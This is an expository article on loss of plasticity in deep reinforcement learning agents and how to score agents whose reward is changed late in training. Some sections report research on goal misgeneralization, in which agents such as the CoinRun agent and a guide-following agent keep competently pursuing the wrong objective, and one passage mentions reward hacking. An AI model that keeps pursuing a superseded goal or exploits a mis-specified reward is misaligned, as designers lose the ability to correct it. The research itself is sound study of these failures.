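# Retraining reinforcement learning agents on a changed reward after they have lost plasticity

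## Reinforcement learning agents, changed rewards and loss of plasticity

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program has learned in a neural network. Since about 2021, researchers have documented that after long training, such a network often learns new things more slowly, or less well, than a newly initialised network of the same design. They call this loss of plasticity. It matters in practice when someone changes the reward late in training, because the network then has to learn something new when it may be least able to.

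In a toy example, a program moves around a grid in which pieces of fruit appear. It gets a reward of +1 for each red piece it collects and −1 for each blue piece. After long training, it collects the red fruit and avoids the blue. Its designer then swaps the two values but leaves the grid, the moves and the fruit as they were. A *reward change* is any change to the reward during training that leaves the workings of the environment alone. The fruit swap is a *reward reversal*, a reward change that flips the sign. The *old objective* is what was rewarded before the swap (collecting red fruit), and the *new objective* is what is rewarded afterwards (collecting blue fruit). After the swap, the program might go on collecting red fruit, or it might become bad at collecting anything useful.

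### How an agent learns from reward

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each step, the agent observes the *state*, which in the fruit grid is its own position and the position and colour of every fruit, and picks an *action*, such as moving left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, which usually gives each action a probability.

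Agents learn to maximise the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, and the agent does slightly better by taking the shorter route. The *value function* V(s) is the return an agent can expect if it follows its policy from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Both depend on the reward function, so when the designer swaps the fruit, nearly every value the agent has learned becomes wrong, even though nothing in the grid moves.

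One family of agents learns values and reads the policy off them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known member, the deep Q-network or DQN. Its network predicts Q for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small probability ε it acts at random so as to keep trying alternatives. In the Atari experiments ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there. The agent stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state in a *replay buffer*, which in this case held the latest million frames. Training draws random batches from the buffer and moves the prediction Q(s, a) towards the target

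$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where s′ is the next state. Only r in this target is evidence from the environment. The rest is the network's own estimate of what comes later. And since r comes out of the buffer, it is the reward that applied when the agent stored the record, which may no longer be the reward that applies now.

Policy-gradient agents adjust the policy directly. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), developed at OpenAI (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*), the network outputs action probabilities. The agent runs its current policy for a stretch and estimates each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. Training then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. PPO makes several passes over each batch of data, then discards it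 and collects a new one. To stop those passes from moving the policy too far, clipping removes any gain from pushing an action's probability outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any such limit. Designers can also add a bonus for *policy entropy*, a measure of how random the agent's choice of action is. PPO needs enough randomness because it learns only from what its current policy does, and an action it almost never takes supplies almost no data.

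*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network and a Q-network together from a replay buffer to maximise the return plus an entropy bonus.

### Plasticity and its loss

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to learn from new data or fit new targets. Nobody can read its loss off a falling score alone, since the new task may simply be harder than the old one. Researchers therefore compare the trained network with a fresh one. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, put the comparison into a formula that covers most earlier definitions. Take a network through a series of tasks and record its error c after it has trained on the last of them. Then take a newly initialised network, train it on the last task only, with the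 same optimiser, and record its error too. In simplified notation, the loss of plasticity is

$$C = c(\theta_{\text{trained}}) - c(\theta_{\text{fresh}}).$$

A positive C means that the earlier training did harm, and a negative C means that it helped.

Earlier training can first help and then hurt within a single experiment. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify images, starting with five classes and adding five at a time up to 100. Accuracy would fall anyway as classes were added, so at each stage they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. They also used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards over a floor whose friction never changed.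 Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. An agent's own behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from, so it can lose plasticity even when the task stays the same. Anyone who changes the reward late in training therefore needs to know what state the agent was in before the change.

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measure plasticity by copying the network during training. They give the copy 2,000 optimisation steps to fit arbitrary targets, unrelated to the task, on inputs from the agent's replay buffer. They compare the result with the network's performance on the same exercise at initialisation. The copy never acts, so exploration does not affect the measurement.

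Other work uses the agent's score instead of this probe. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) does so openly, arguing that nobody can test for plasticity loss directly because its underlying cause has not yet been identified. Using the score is reasonable when the aim is to build a better agent, but it is a serious limitation for the fruit question, because an agent can score worse than a *fresh agent* (newly initialised and trained only on the new reward) even when its network could fit the new values well.

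People often confuse plasticity loss with *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that learns a new task gets worse at an old one. In the fruit grid, forgetting how to seek out red would do no harm, since the agent now loses points for red. Loss of plasticity would make it harder for the agent to learn to seek out blue.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) distinguished loss of plasticity from forgetting by training an agent on Atari games in rotation. The agent was Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and it played each game for 20 million frames before moving to the next, without resetting its weights. An agent that had only forgotten a game would start badly when the game came round again, then recover to the level it reached on its first visit. Rainbow often ended below that level, and in some games it eventually showed no improvement.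 The authors suspect that it suffered from both problems. They call the results demonstrative, and each curve averages only five runs because a single experiment could take over a month. Changing the game alters the images and rules as well as the reward, so the results do not show the effect of changing the reward alone.

Poor *generalisation* is a separate problem, in which a network does badly on inputs it has not met, as when a fruit agent trained on one grid layout does badly on another. Some authors use "plasticity" for this. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams, for instance, found in 2020 that a network trained first on half of a dataset and then on all of it ended up less accurate than one trained on all of it from the start. For a changed reward, the relevant sense is the narrower one that Lyle and colleagues test, which is whether the network can reduce its error on the data it is currently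 training on. A network may fail at this because, for example, many of its units have gone dormant (their output stays at or near zero whatever the input). It could still represent the right answer in principle, but gradient descent can no longer find it.

In the early 2000s, psychologists noticed that small neural networks learned examples less well if the examples arrived late in training. Shibhansh Dohare and co-workers introduced the term "loss of plasticity" in 2021. In 2022, *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney) described "capacity loss", in which networks that have fitted one set of targets after another become slower to fit the next. The same year, *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues) named the "primacy bias", an agent's tendency to overfit its earliest experience in a way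 that impairs later learning. In 2023, Abbas and colleagues proposed that these were instances of one problem. Also in 2023, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues) showed the effect outside reinforcement learning. Over a sequence of 2,000 image-classification tasks, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, roughly the accuracy of a simple linear network.

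Researchers have since studied the causes but have not settled them. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, find that in PPO the spread of the policy's random actions significantly affects how much plasticity the agent loses, which ties exploration and plasticity together more closely than their definitions suggest. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents with noise added to their observations and actions. In the hardest of these settings, agents failed mainly because value learning was unstable, and gradual plasticity loss came second, so a long-trained agent that does badly has not necessarily lost plasticity.

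### Red fruit after the swap

Some delay after a reward change is inevitable even for a healthy network. Suppose a DQN agent stands beside a red fruit, and its network values the state after eating it at 4, mostly because more red fruit lies further on. With γ at 0.99, the target for eating the fruit is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96 before the swap and −1 + 0.99 × 4 = 2.96 just after it. The target stays high because the 4 is still based on the old reward for the later fruit. Those later values also have to fall before blue looks better, and each needs its own corrections. Meanwhile, records from before the swap remain in the buffer with a reward of +1 for red, which pushes the estimates back up.

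An agent that keeps eating red fruit for a while after the swap has not necessarily lost plasticity. To test for a loss, it has to be compared with a fresh agent, and then with an agent that had the same start but a shorter history before the swap. Even then, a low score is ambiguous. The network may no longer be able to fit new targets, or it may fit them well enough while the policy has stopped trying blue fruit or the replay buffer still supplies the old rewards.

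We also can't always tell from the score what the agent is doing. After the reversal, an agent that competently collects ten red fruits earns −10, and one that wanders into a corner and stays there earns 0, so their scores differ. If the designer had made red worth nothing instead of −1, both agents would earn 0, although the first would still be doing its old task perfectly. *Persistence* is competent behaviour that still serves the old objective. *Poor fit* is a low reward from an agent that has become bad at the task and serves neither objective well.

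Some reward changes require no new behaviour. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same for any agent that maximises only return, although the values its network must predict grow tenfold. SAC is an exception because its entropy bonus does not grow with the reward. The original DQN would train on exactly the same rewards as before, because Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1.

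The reversal is the case that matters in practice, because designers do get rewards wrong. Murphy describes *reward hacking*, in which an agent maximises the reward as written but the result is not what its user wanted. The obvious remedy is to correct the reward and continue training, which keeps whatever the agent has learned about getting around its environment. The alternative is to start again with a new network. Dohare and colleagues noted in 2024 that this is what practitioners most often do when they have substantial new data, and that it can cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model. Developers also use PPO, the algorithm that trained the ant that stopped walking, to fit language models to human feedback.

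The consequences for the designer depend on how the remedy fails. If the agent can no longer collect fruit, the designer has wasted some computing time, but the failure is easy to see. The remedy may instead leave an agent that is still good at collecting red fruit, which the new reward penalises.

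## Pursuing the old objective versus learning the new one badly

An agent that still pursues the old objective and an agent that has learned the new one badly both earn a low return on the new reward, so a designer who has swapped the fruit rewards needs another measurement to tell them apart. The natural choice is the return the agent would have earned under the old reward. This requires no extra training, because the designer can record what the agent does in the grid and compute the return of that behaviour under each reward function.

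Write J_old(π) for the average return of a policy π under the old reward, and J_new(π) for its average return under the new one. A return of 3 may be excellent in one game and terrible in another, so each score needs a bottom and a top. The usual bottom is a *random policy*, which picks every available action with equal probability. For the old reward, a sensible top is the agent's own score just before the change. For the new reward, it is the score that a fresh agent reaches once it has finished learning. This gives two scaled scores:

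$$s_{\text{old}}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\text{old}}(\pi) - J_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{before}}) - J_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{random}})}, \qquad s_{\text{new}}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\text{new}}(\pi) - J_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{fresh}}) - J_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{random}})}.$$

A score of 0 means the agent matches random choice, 1 means it matches the comparison agent, and a negative score means it does worse than random choice.

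In *persistence*, s_old stays near 1 and s_new stays low for a stretch of training after the reward change. In *poor fit*, both scores are low but the agent remains active, wandering around and picking up fruit of either colour to little benefit. With an *inactive policy*, both scores are also low, but the agent has stopped doing anything that could earn or lose reward. In *full adaptation*, s_new reaches about 1 in roughly the training time that a fresh agent needs. In *slow adaptation*, s_new also reaches about 1, but later than it does for a fresh agent.

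These terms describe behaviour without identifying its cause. A network that cannot fit new targets might keep the old policy, which would look like persistence, or damage it, which would look like poor fit. When the reward changes, every agent has an s_old of 1, and a slowly adapting agent may persist for a long while before it improves. An experimenter therefore has to report how long persistence lasted as well as whether it occurred.

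### Failures of capability and failures of goal

Researchers first drew a similar distinction for trained agents in unfamiliar situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish capability failures, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible, from *goal misgeneralization*, in which it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

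The main example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. The researchers trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin on the way.

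An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often their agent would have touched an invisible coin. The agent missed the real coin slightly less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so it paid some attention to it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

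In CoinRun, the coin was worth 10 points throughout and the agent's weights stayed fixed after the coin moved, so the experiment did not test retraining on a changed reward. Langosco and colleagues report that the failure became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Those agents saw randomly placed coins from the start of training, so the result does not show that a little retraining would correct an agent that had already learned to run right. Shah and colleagues also varied the coin's position during training, and an agent that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere in the level. Neither result shows how long an agent that already ignores the coin would take to learn to collect it.

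Shah and colleagues add a condition to the definition. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they provisionally take to mean that it can learn the task quickly compared with learning from scratch. This test is close to the comparison with a fresh agent, but it gives an odd result for agents that have lost plasticity. Suppose the fruit agent still collects red expertly, but its network has become so hard to train that it learns to collect blue no faster than a fresh agent would. On their definition, it is not capable of the new task, so its pursuit of red counts as a failure of capability. On the two-score definition, it counts as persistence. The two-score definition suits a changed reward better, because it lets the designer answer the easier question of what the agent is doing without settling why it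 cannot stop.

### Scoring an agent on both rewards

The value of the old score depends on the kind of reward change. Suppose the fruit agent can collect ten pieces of fruit in an episode, and an agent in a separate task earns 1 point for reaching a marked square, which the designer then moves. Typical returns would be as follows.

| Outcome | Fruit swap, new reward | Fruit swap, old reward | Moved square, new reward | Moved square, old reward |
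|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adaptation | +10 | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence | −10 | +10 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor fit | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Inactive policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the moved square, only the old reward separates persistence from poor fit.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used this kind of double scoring on a mouse that earns reward for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, agents trained in the standard way did badly in test mazes with the cheese away from the corner, but scored well in those same mazes on a substitute reward for reaching the corner. They also did well in mazes with the cheese in the corner. This shows that they could still find their way around, but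 not which goal they were pursuing, because both rewards call for the same behaviour there. As in CoinRun, the mixture of mazes was in place from the start and the reward for cheese never changed.

A designer who moves a goal can use both checks, but must account for any overlap between the objectives. If the new square lies just beyond the old one, a fresh agent trained only on the new reward will also cross the old square, so it will score high on the old reward without pursuing it. The fresh agent's score on the old reward shows how high a score to expect from overlap alone.

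In the fruit swap, a red fruit now loses the agent a point instead of earning one, and a blue fruit does the reverse, so J_old is always exactly −J_new and adds no information. Comparing the new score with a random policy's is more useful. If the grid holds as many red fruits as blue, a random policy collects equal numbers on average and earns about 0. An agent that cannot find fruit or tell the colours apart also scores near 0, because it cannot reliably collect more red than blue. To earn −10, an agent has to collect ten more red fruits than blue, so a score well below the random policy's shows that the agent is still pursuing the old objective.

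Neuroscientists use the same reasoning on animals that have learned which of two objects earns a reward and then have the reward switched to the other. A primate study, *Early-life medial pulvinar disruption drives schizophrenia-relevant prefrontal inhibitory and cognitive deficits*, divides each animal's trials into stretches. It labels a stretch "perseverative" if the animal chose correctly significantly less often than chance, "learning" if it was within the range of chance, and "achieving" if it was above. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also uses chance as its baseline, rating a policy by how much better a given reward function predicts its actions than random choice would. It mentions the view that a policy should count as negatively goal-directed towards a reward on which it does as badly as possible. On that view, an agent that keeps pursuing the old reward after a reversal would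 count as negatively goal-directed towards the new one.

Chance can be a misleading benchmark, though. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that random actions do little in some environments and could do great damage in others. If the fruit grid also had pits, a random policy might average −5 by falling into them. An agent that avoids the pits but still takes four more red fruits than blue would then score −4 and appear better than chance. The experimenter can guard against this by also reporting the score of an agent that stands still. Marklund and colleagues also note that Langosco and Shah never specify how low a reward must be to count as "low". "Near 1" for s_old is similarly undefined, and the best an experimenter can do is choose a cut-off before seeing the results.

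How far a score falls below chance also matters. Suppose two agents are tested for one episode after the swap. One takes 6 red fruits and 4 blue, and the other takes 3 red and 1 blue. Each earns −2 on the new reward and would have earned +2 on the old one. If both agents used to collect ten red fruits per episode, and a fresh agent learns to collect ten blue, then each of the two has an s_old of 0.2 and an s_new of −0.2.

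The agents nevertheless differ in both skill and preference. The ten-fruit agent still gets around the grid as competently as before, while the four-fruit agent has lost most of that skill. Red makes up 60% of the fruit the ten-fruit agent takes and 75% of what the four-fruit agent takes. The ten-fruit agent may be halfway from collecting only red to collecting only blue, in which case a little more training might complete the change. The four-fruit agent is closer to a poor fit to the new reward, with some of its old preference remaining.

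A single return can't distinguish an agent pursuing the old objective from one that has learned the new objective badly, and in a reversal, adding the return under the old reward doesn't help. The experimenter needs the counts by colour, because the total measures competence and the share of red measures direction. One episode is also far too few, since an agent blind to colour would take at least 6 red out of 10 about 38% of the time, and at least 3 red out of 4 about 31% of the time.

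Even the counts combine two behaviours, because an agent serving the old objective in the fruit grid both seeks red and avoids blue. *The rat's not for turning* (Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues, 2015), a review of animal experiments, treats these as separate sources of error after a reversal. An animal may keep approaching what used to be rewarded (*perseverance*) or keep avoiding what was not (*learned non-reward*). Experimenters separate the two by replacing one of the old objects with a new one.

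The same could be done to the fruit agent. One test would replace blue fruit with yellow fruit, which the agent has never seen, and leave red at −1. If the agent still takes red, its old avoidance of blue cannot be the reason. Another would replace red with yellow, leave blue at +1, and check whether the agent still avoids blue. Separating the two behaviours also helps in interpreting a score of 0, because an agent that has learned to leave red alone but never touches blue would look like an inactive policy in the table, although it has kept half of its old behaviour.

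### An agent that has not changed at all

If the designer has swapped the rewards but not yet trained the agent any further, its weights are unchanged. It collects red fruit as well as it did before, and its s_old is 1. It is not obvious whether the agent is pursuing a goal or only acting from habit.

Psychologists have a standard test for this in animals, called *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food undesirable, for instance by feeding the rat until it is full. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat cannot learn the food's new value during the test. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), a goal-directed rat should stop pressing, whereas a habitual one should continue.

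By that standard the unchanged fruit agent acts from habit, but any DQN or standard PPO agent would fail the test before retraining, whatever it had learned. These agents do not receive the reward as an input when they choose an action, so a new reward can change their policy only by changing their weights. Devaluation is informative for them only after they have experienced the new reward, and by then the test measures how quickly they learn.

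The animal evidence is a loose guide. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports studies in which animals responded to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. Its model of the experiment changes the food's value from +1 to −1, as the swap does to red fruit. This would suggest that long-trained agents should pursue the old objective for longer. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that an incomplete devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits.

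Changing the reward does not always change the best behaviour. Collecting red fruit is still right if the designer only halves its value, or if every reward grows tenfold. Before calling any behaviour persistent, the experimenter has to check that the new reward favours something else.

### A misleading guide and a tree-cutter

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that keeps losing points even though it can observe the losses. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* introduced the agent in 2022. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, receiving +1 for each sphere in the right order and −1 for a wrong one. During training, a scripted bot that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the route after the bot left.

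Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, collected one penalty after another, and scored far below a random policy, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. When they instead turned the same agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a failure of capability.

The agent's weights stayed fixed throughout these tests, but unlike the CoinRun agent, it has a memory and receives its most recent reward as an input. It could in principle have noticed the penalties and started to explore within the episode. It had never needed to, because the bots it trained with knew the right order. This is strong evidence that the agent was competently pursuing something other than the reward. It is not evidence of persistence after a reward change, because the guide's behaviour changed while the reward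 function stayed the same, and following the guide had never earned anything in itself. The result also doesn't show what the agent would have done if training had continued with the bad guide.

In another of their examples, the agent did keep learning. It earns +1 for each tree it cuts down in a 10 by 10 grid that holds up to ten trees. New trees are more likely to appear when more are standing. By Shah and colleagues' formula, the chance of a new tree is about 9% with one tree left but one in a million with none, so the best policy is to cut sparingly when trees are scarce. The environment is never reset, and training updates the agent's weights the whole time.

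At first the agent was clumsy, and getting better at cutting trees always increased its reward. It then became good enough to clear the grid completely in most copies of the environment, and its reward fell to almost zero for a long period. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and the reward recovered. When the chance of regrowth from an empty grid was exactly zero, neither recovered.

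The reward function did not change here either, but the agent's own success made a once rewarding behaviour ruinous, so the agent had to adapt much as it would after a reward change. Shah and colleagues also used a measure very close to an old-objective score. They took policies saved at various points in training and placed each in a grid where felled trees grew back at once, so that fast cutting was the best strategy. They then scaled each policy's return so that a random policy scored 0 and a policy that always went for the trees scored 1.

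Around the time of the collapse, the agent scored well above 0 even with only one to three trees in the grid. It could still cut competently, but its reward was near zero because it kept cutting when there were few trees. Later it learned to stop in those cases, and its score with one to three trees fell to about 0 while its score with seven or more stayed high.

That is persistence followed by slow adaptation. We can infer little about plasticity from the delay, because an agent in a bare grid has almost nothing to learn from, and the experiment did not include a fresh agent in an equally bare grid for comparison. The experiment does show that persistence need not be permanent in an agent that is still learning. Researchers have also changed the reward itself during training, which removes some of these ambiguities.

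### Evidence that would justify speaking of a goal

Persistence, as defined by the two scores, does not imply that the agent has anything like a goal. Shah and colleagues say the same of their own term, which requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well. Still, an agent that finds red fruit wherever it is differs from one that repeats memorised moves that happen to take it past some.

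Testing the agent in new states can reveal that difference. In the fruit grid, the designer could start the agent in unfamiliar places, put walls across its usual routes, and move the red fruit. If the agent still reaches red fruit efficiently, it has learned something general about red fruit, but if it heads for the squares where the fruit used to be, it has learned a route or a place. The designer should keep the weights fixed during the test so that the agent does not learn the new layout.

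Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They took paths through a small grid and compared two explanations for each. Either an agent was trying to reach some square, or a mechanism was reacting in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. The goal explanation received a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led reliably from any starting point to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

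They generated these paths by rule to imitate the two kinds of failure, so the result shows that the method can work but doesn't show that any trained network would pass it. They also say the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

Testing an agent in new states can also show that its apparent goal does not explain its behaviour. The CoinRun agent seemed to be heading for the wall at the end of the level, and its value estimates were highest there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials and kept going right. Its policy and value function had learned different things, so reaching the wall was not the goal of its behaviour. Similarly, after a swap, a fruit agent's value estimates might already favour blue while its policy still heads for red, or the reverse.

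That is one reason to look inside the network as well. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), which proposes devaluation tests for language-model agents, concludes that behaviour alone does little to narrow the possible explanations, and relies instead on direct interventions in the agent. In the game Craftax, researchers have also intervened directly after reward changes, by transplanting network weights.

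## Experiments that reverse, swap, move or rescale the reward

Researchers have changed the reward during training in several environments, most often to test a new algorithm or to show that a standard one adapts poorly. They usually report the return on the current reward, but few include a freshly initialized agent for comparison or a score on the old objective. In some cases, readers can infer part of this missing information from the design of the task.

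### Reversals in Jelly Bean World

*Jelly Bean World* (Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell, 2020) introduced a testbed that closely resembles the fruit grid. The agent moves over an infinite grid scattered with items such as jelly beans and onions, and sees only the cells near it. The world never resets, so an agent that gets stuck has to free itself.

In one experiment, PPO agents whose network included a memory of earlier observations earned a point for each jelly bean and lost one for each onion. The two values swapped every 100,000 steps. After each swap, the agents effectively learned the task from scratch, and eventually they could learn neither task.

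The result with alternating rewards looks like loss of plasticity, but agents also failed when the reward stayed fixed. Agents that always earned a point for jelly beans and lost one for onions improved for about 1 million steps, then declined and eventually collected nothing. When Platanios and colleagues watched them, some agents were stuck in an area they had already emptied of jelly beans, and the rest were turning on the spot. Alternating the rewards may have made the problem worse, but these inactive policies appeared without it.

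The reward measurement also obscures any persistence of the old behavior. Each point on the curve averages the last 100,000 steps, which is exactly the time between two reversals, so halfway through a phase, half of the average still comes from the previous phase. If an agent kept collecting onions for 20,000 steps after they became harmful, the effect would be hard to make out on the curve.

In a milder test, Platanios and colleagues did include something like a fresh agent, trained from the start on the final reward, which was again +1 for jelly beans and −1 for onions. Some other agents first learned only to collect jelly beans, and others first learned only to avoid onions. The agents that started with jelly beans learned the full task fastest, although all the agents eventually performed about equally well. Learning to collect jelly beans first helped because the final reward still favoured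 that behaviour and only added a penalty for onions. Learning to avoid onions first did not help in this way, perhaps because an agent can avoid onions by staying still.

### Sudden and gradual inversions

*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler Jelly Bean World with two kinds of item, green and red, equally common and easy to reach. Green began at +1 and red at −1. In runs of 2 million steps, the researchers either flipped the two values suddenly or moved them gradually to their opposites, over intervals of 1 million or 100,000 steps. They trained PPO and DQN agents on all four schedules, with five runs each, and also trained agents on a fixed reward.

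The two colours are equally common, so the inverted task is about as hard as the original. A fresh agent would therefore learn the inverted task roughly as fast as an agent whose reward function never changes learns at the start of training.

PPO adapted well when the reward was inverted gradually over 1 million steps, and its earlier training seemed to help. It did worse when the same inversion was sudden. Sudden inversions every 100,000 steps were the hardest schedule, and gradual inversions at that pace were only slightly easier. DQN failed on all four schedules.

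The reward curves can't establish that agents adapt faster to gradual change. If the values move in a straight line, green is still worth more than red until the halfway point, so the agent is right to keep collecting green until then. After that, the penalty for green starts at zero and grows slowly. An agent that needs another 100,000 steps to switch colours loses an average of 0.1 points per green item over that time, compared with a full point after a sudden flip, so the same delay produces a dip about a tenth as deep. A fair comparison of the two schedules would require counting items by colour and measuring how long the agent went on preferring green after red had become the better choice.

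PPO did better here than in the experiments of Platanios and colleagues, possibly because the earlier agents' network had memory. Steinparz and colleagues found that a PPO agent with memory learned much less efficiently on their reward shifts and was prone to overfitting. Their two-item world was also easier.

Steinparz and colleagues traced DQN's failures to its declining exploration and the old records in its replay buffer. They shrank the buffer, to 100,000 records in one test and 5,000 in another, and restarted exploration when the reward changed. With these adjustments, DQN recovered from a sudden inversion after 1 million steps. Its network could evidently still learn the inverted reward, so loss of plasticity can't have been the main problem. Steinparz and colleagues consider exploration decisive. They also point out that an agent normally has no advance notice of a change, which makes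 the fix impractical in their setting. A designer who swaps the fruit rewards on purpose knows when the change will happen, and so could use it.

One experiment kept the reward fixed but changed the colours of the items and the background every 500,000 steps. PPO failed completely under the new colours but recovered at once when the original colours returned. An agent can thus do badly for 500,000 steps and keep its old skill, so a low score does not show that the old behaviour is gone.

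### Swaps between unequal rewards

*Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2023) also reports experiments in Jelly Bean World. In its version, some items are always worth +0.1, while the values of others alternate between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps.

Unlike in the fruit swap, the return on the old reward adds information here. Suppose an agent collects ten of the alternating items after a swap. If all ten are of the kind that used to be good, it earns −10 on the new reward and would have earned +20 on the old. If all ten are of the kind that is good now, the figures are +20 and −10. If it takes five of each, it earns +5 on both. The two returns always add up to the number of alternating items collected, so together they reveal both how competent the agent is and which kind it prefers. (The +0.1 items add a small amount to both.)

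A score above zero doesn't prove that an agent has learned the new values, because an agent that can't tell the two kinds of item apart still earns about a quarter as much per item as a fully adapted one.

Anand and Precup designed an agent for this kind of alternation. It estimates value as the sum of two parts:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{permanent}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{transient}}(s,a).$$

The transient part learns at every step from the current reward. When the task changes, the permanent part moves a little towards the sum of the two parts, and the transient part resets to zero. Anand and Precup prove that without the resets and the updates to the permanent part, the method would make exactly the same predictions as ordinary value learning.

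They also prove that, when the policy is fixed and the agent stores values in a table, the permanent part approaches the average of all the tasks' value functions, which is the same as the value under the average reward. In their Jelly Bean World, each kind of alternating item is worth +0.5 on average, so the permanent part would favour collecting both. After each swap, the agent would start with a mild preference for both kinds instead of a strong preference for the wrong one. In the fruit swap, red and blue both average zero, so the permanent part would keep nothing useful except knowledge that doesn't depend on colour.

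Anand and Precup report that the method significantly improved performance, both at predicting values and at choosing actions. They also point out that even an agent that keeps its values in a table, with no neural network, has to choose between holding on to old estimates and overwriting them. Such an agent can't lose plasticity the way a network can, but it still takes time to unlearn, so slow recovery after a reward change may not be due to lost plasticity.

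*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) used the same alternating rewards to study how researchers choose an agent's settings, such as its learning rate. Researchers usually try many settings over the full length of an experiment and report the best. Mesbahi and colleagues argue that nobody could do this for an agent that has to keep adapting after it is in use. They ran DQN for ten phases of 150,000 steps, 1.5 million in total, but chose its settings using only the first 300,000 steps, which covered each version of the reward once. The resulting agent did better than the comparison agent early on but worse over the whole run.

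In Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects, short tuning periods mostly favoured higher learning rates. The best rate was 0.001 when 1% of the run was available for tuning and 0.0001 when the whole run was. The settings that teach an agent its first task fastest may therefore work poorly after later changes, which may partly explain a slow recovery.

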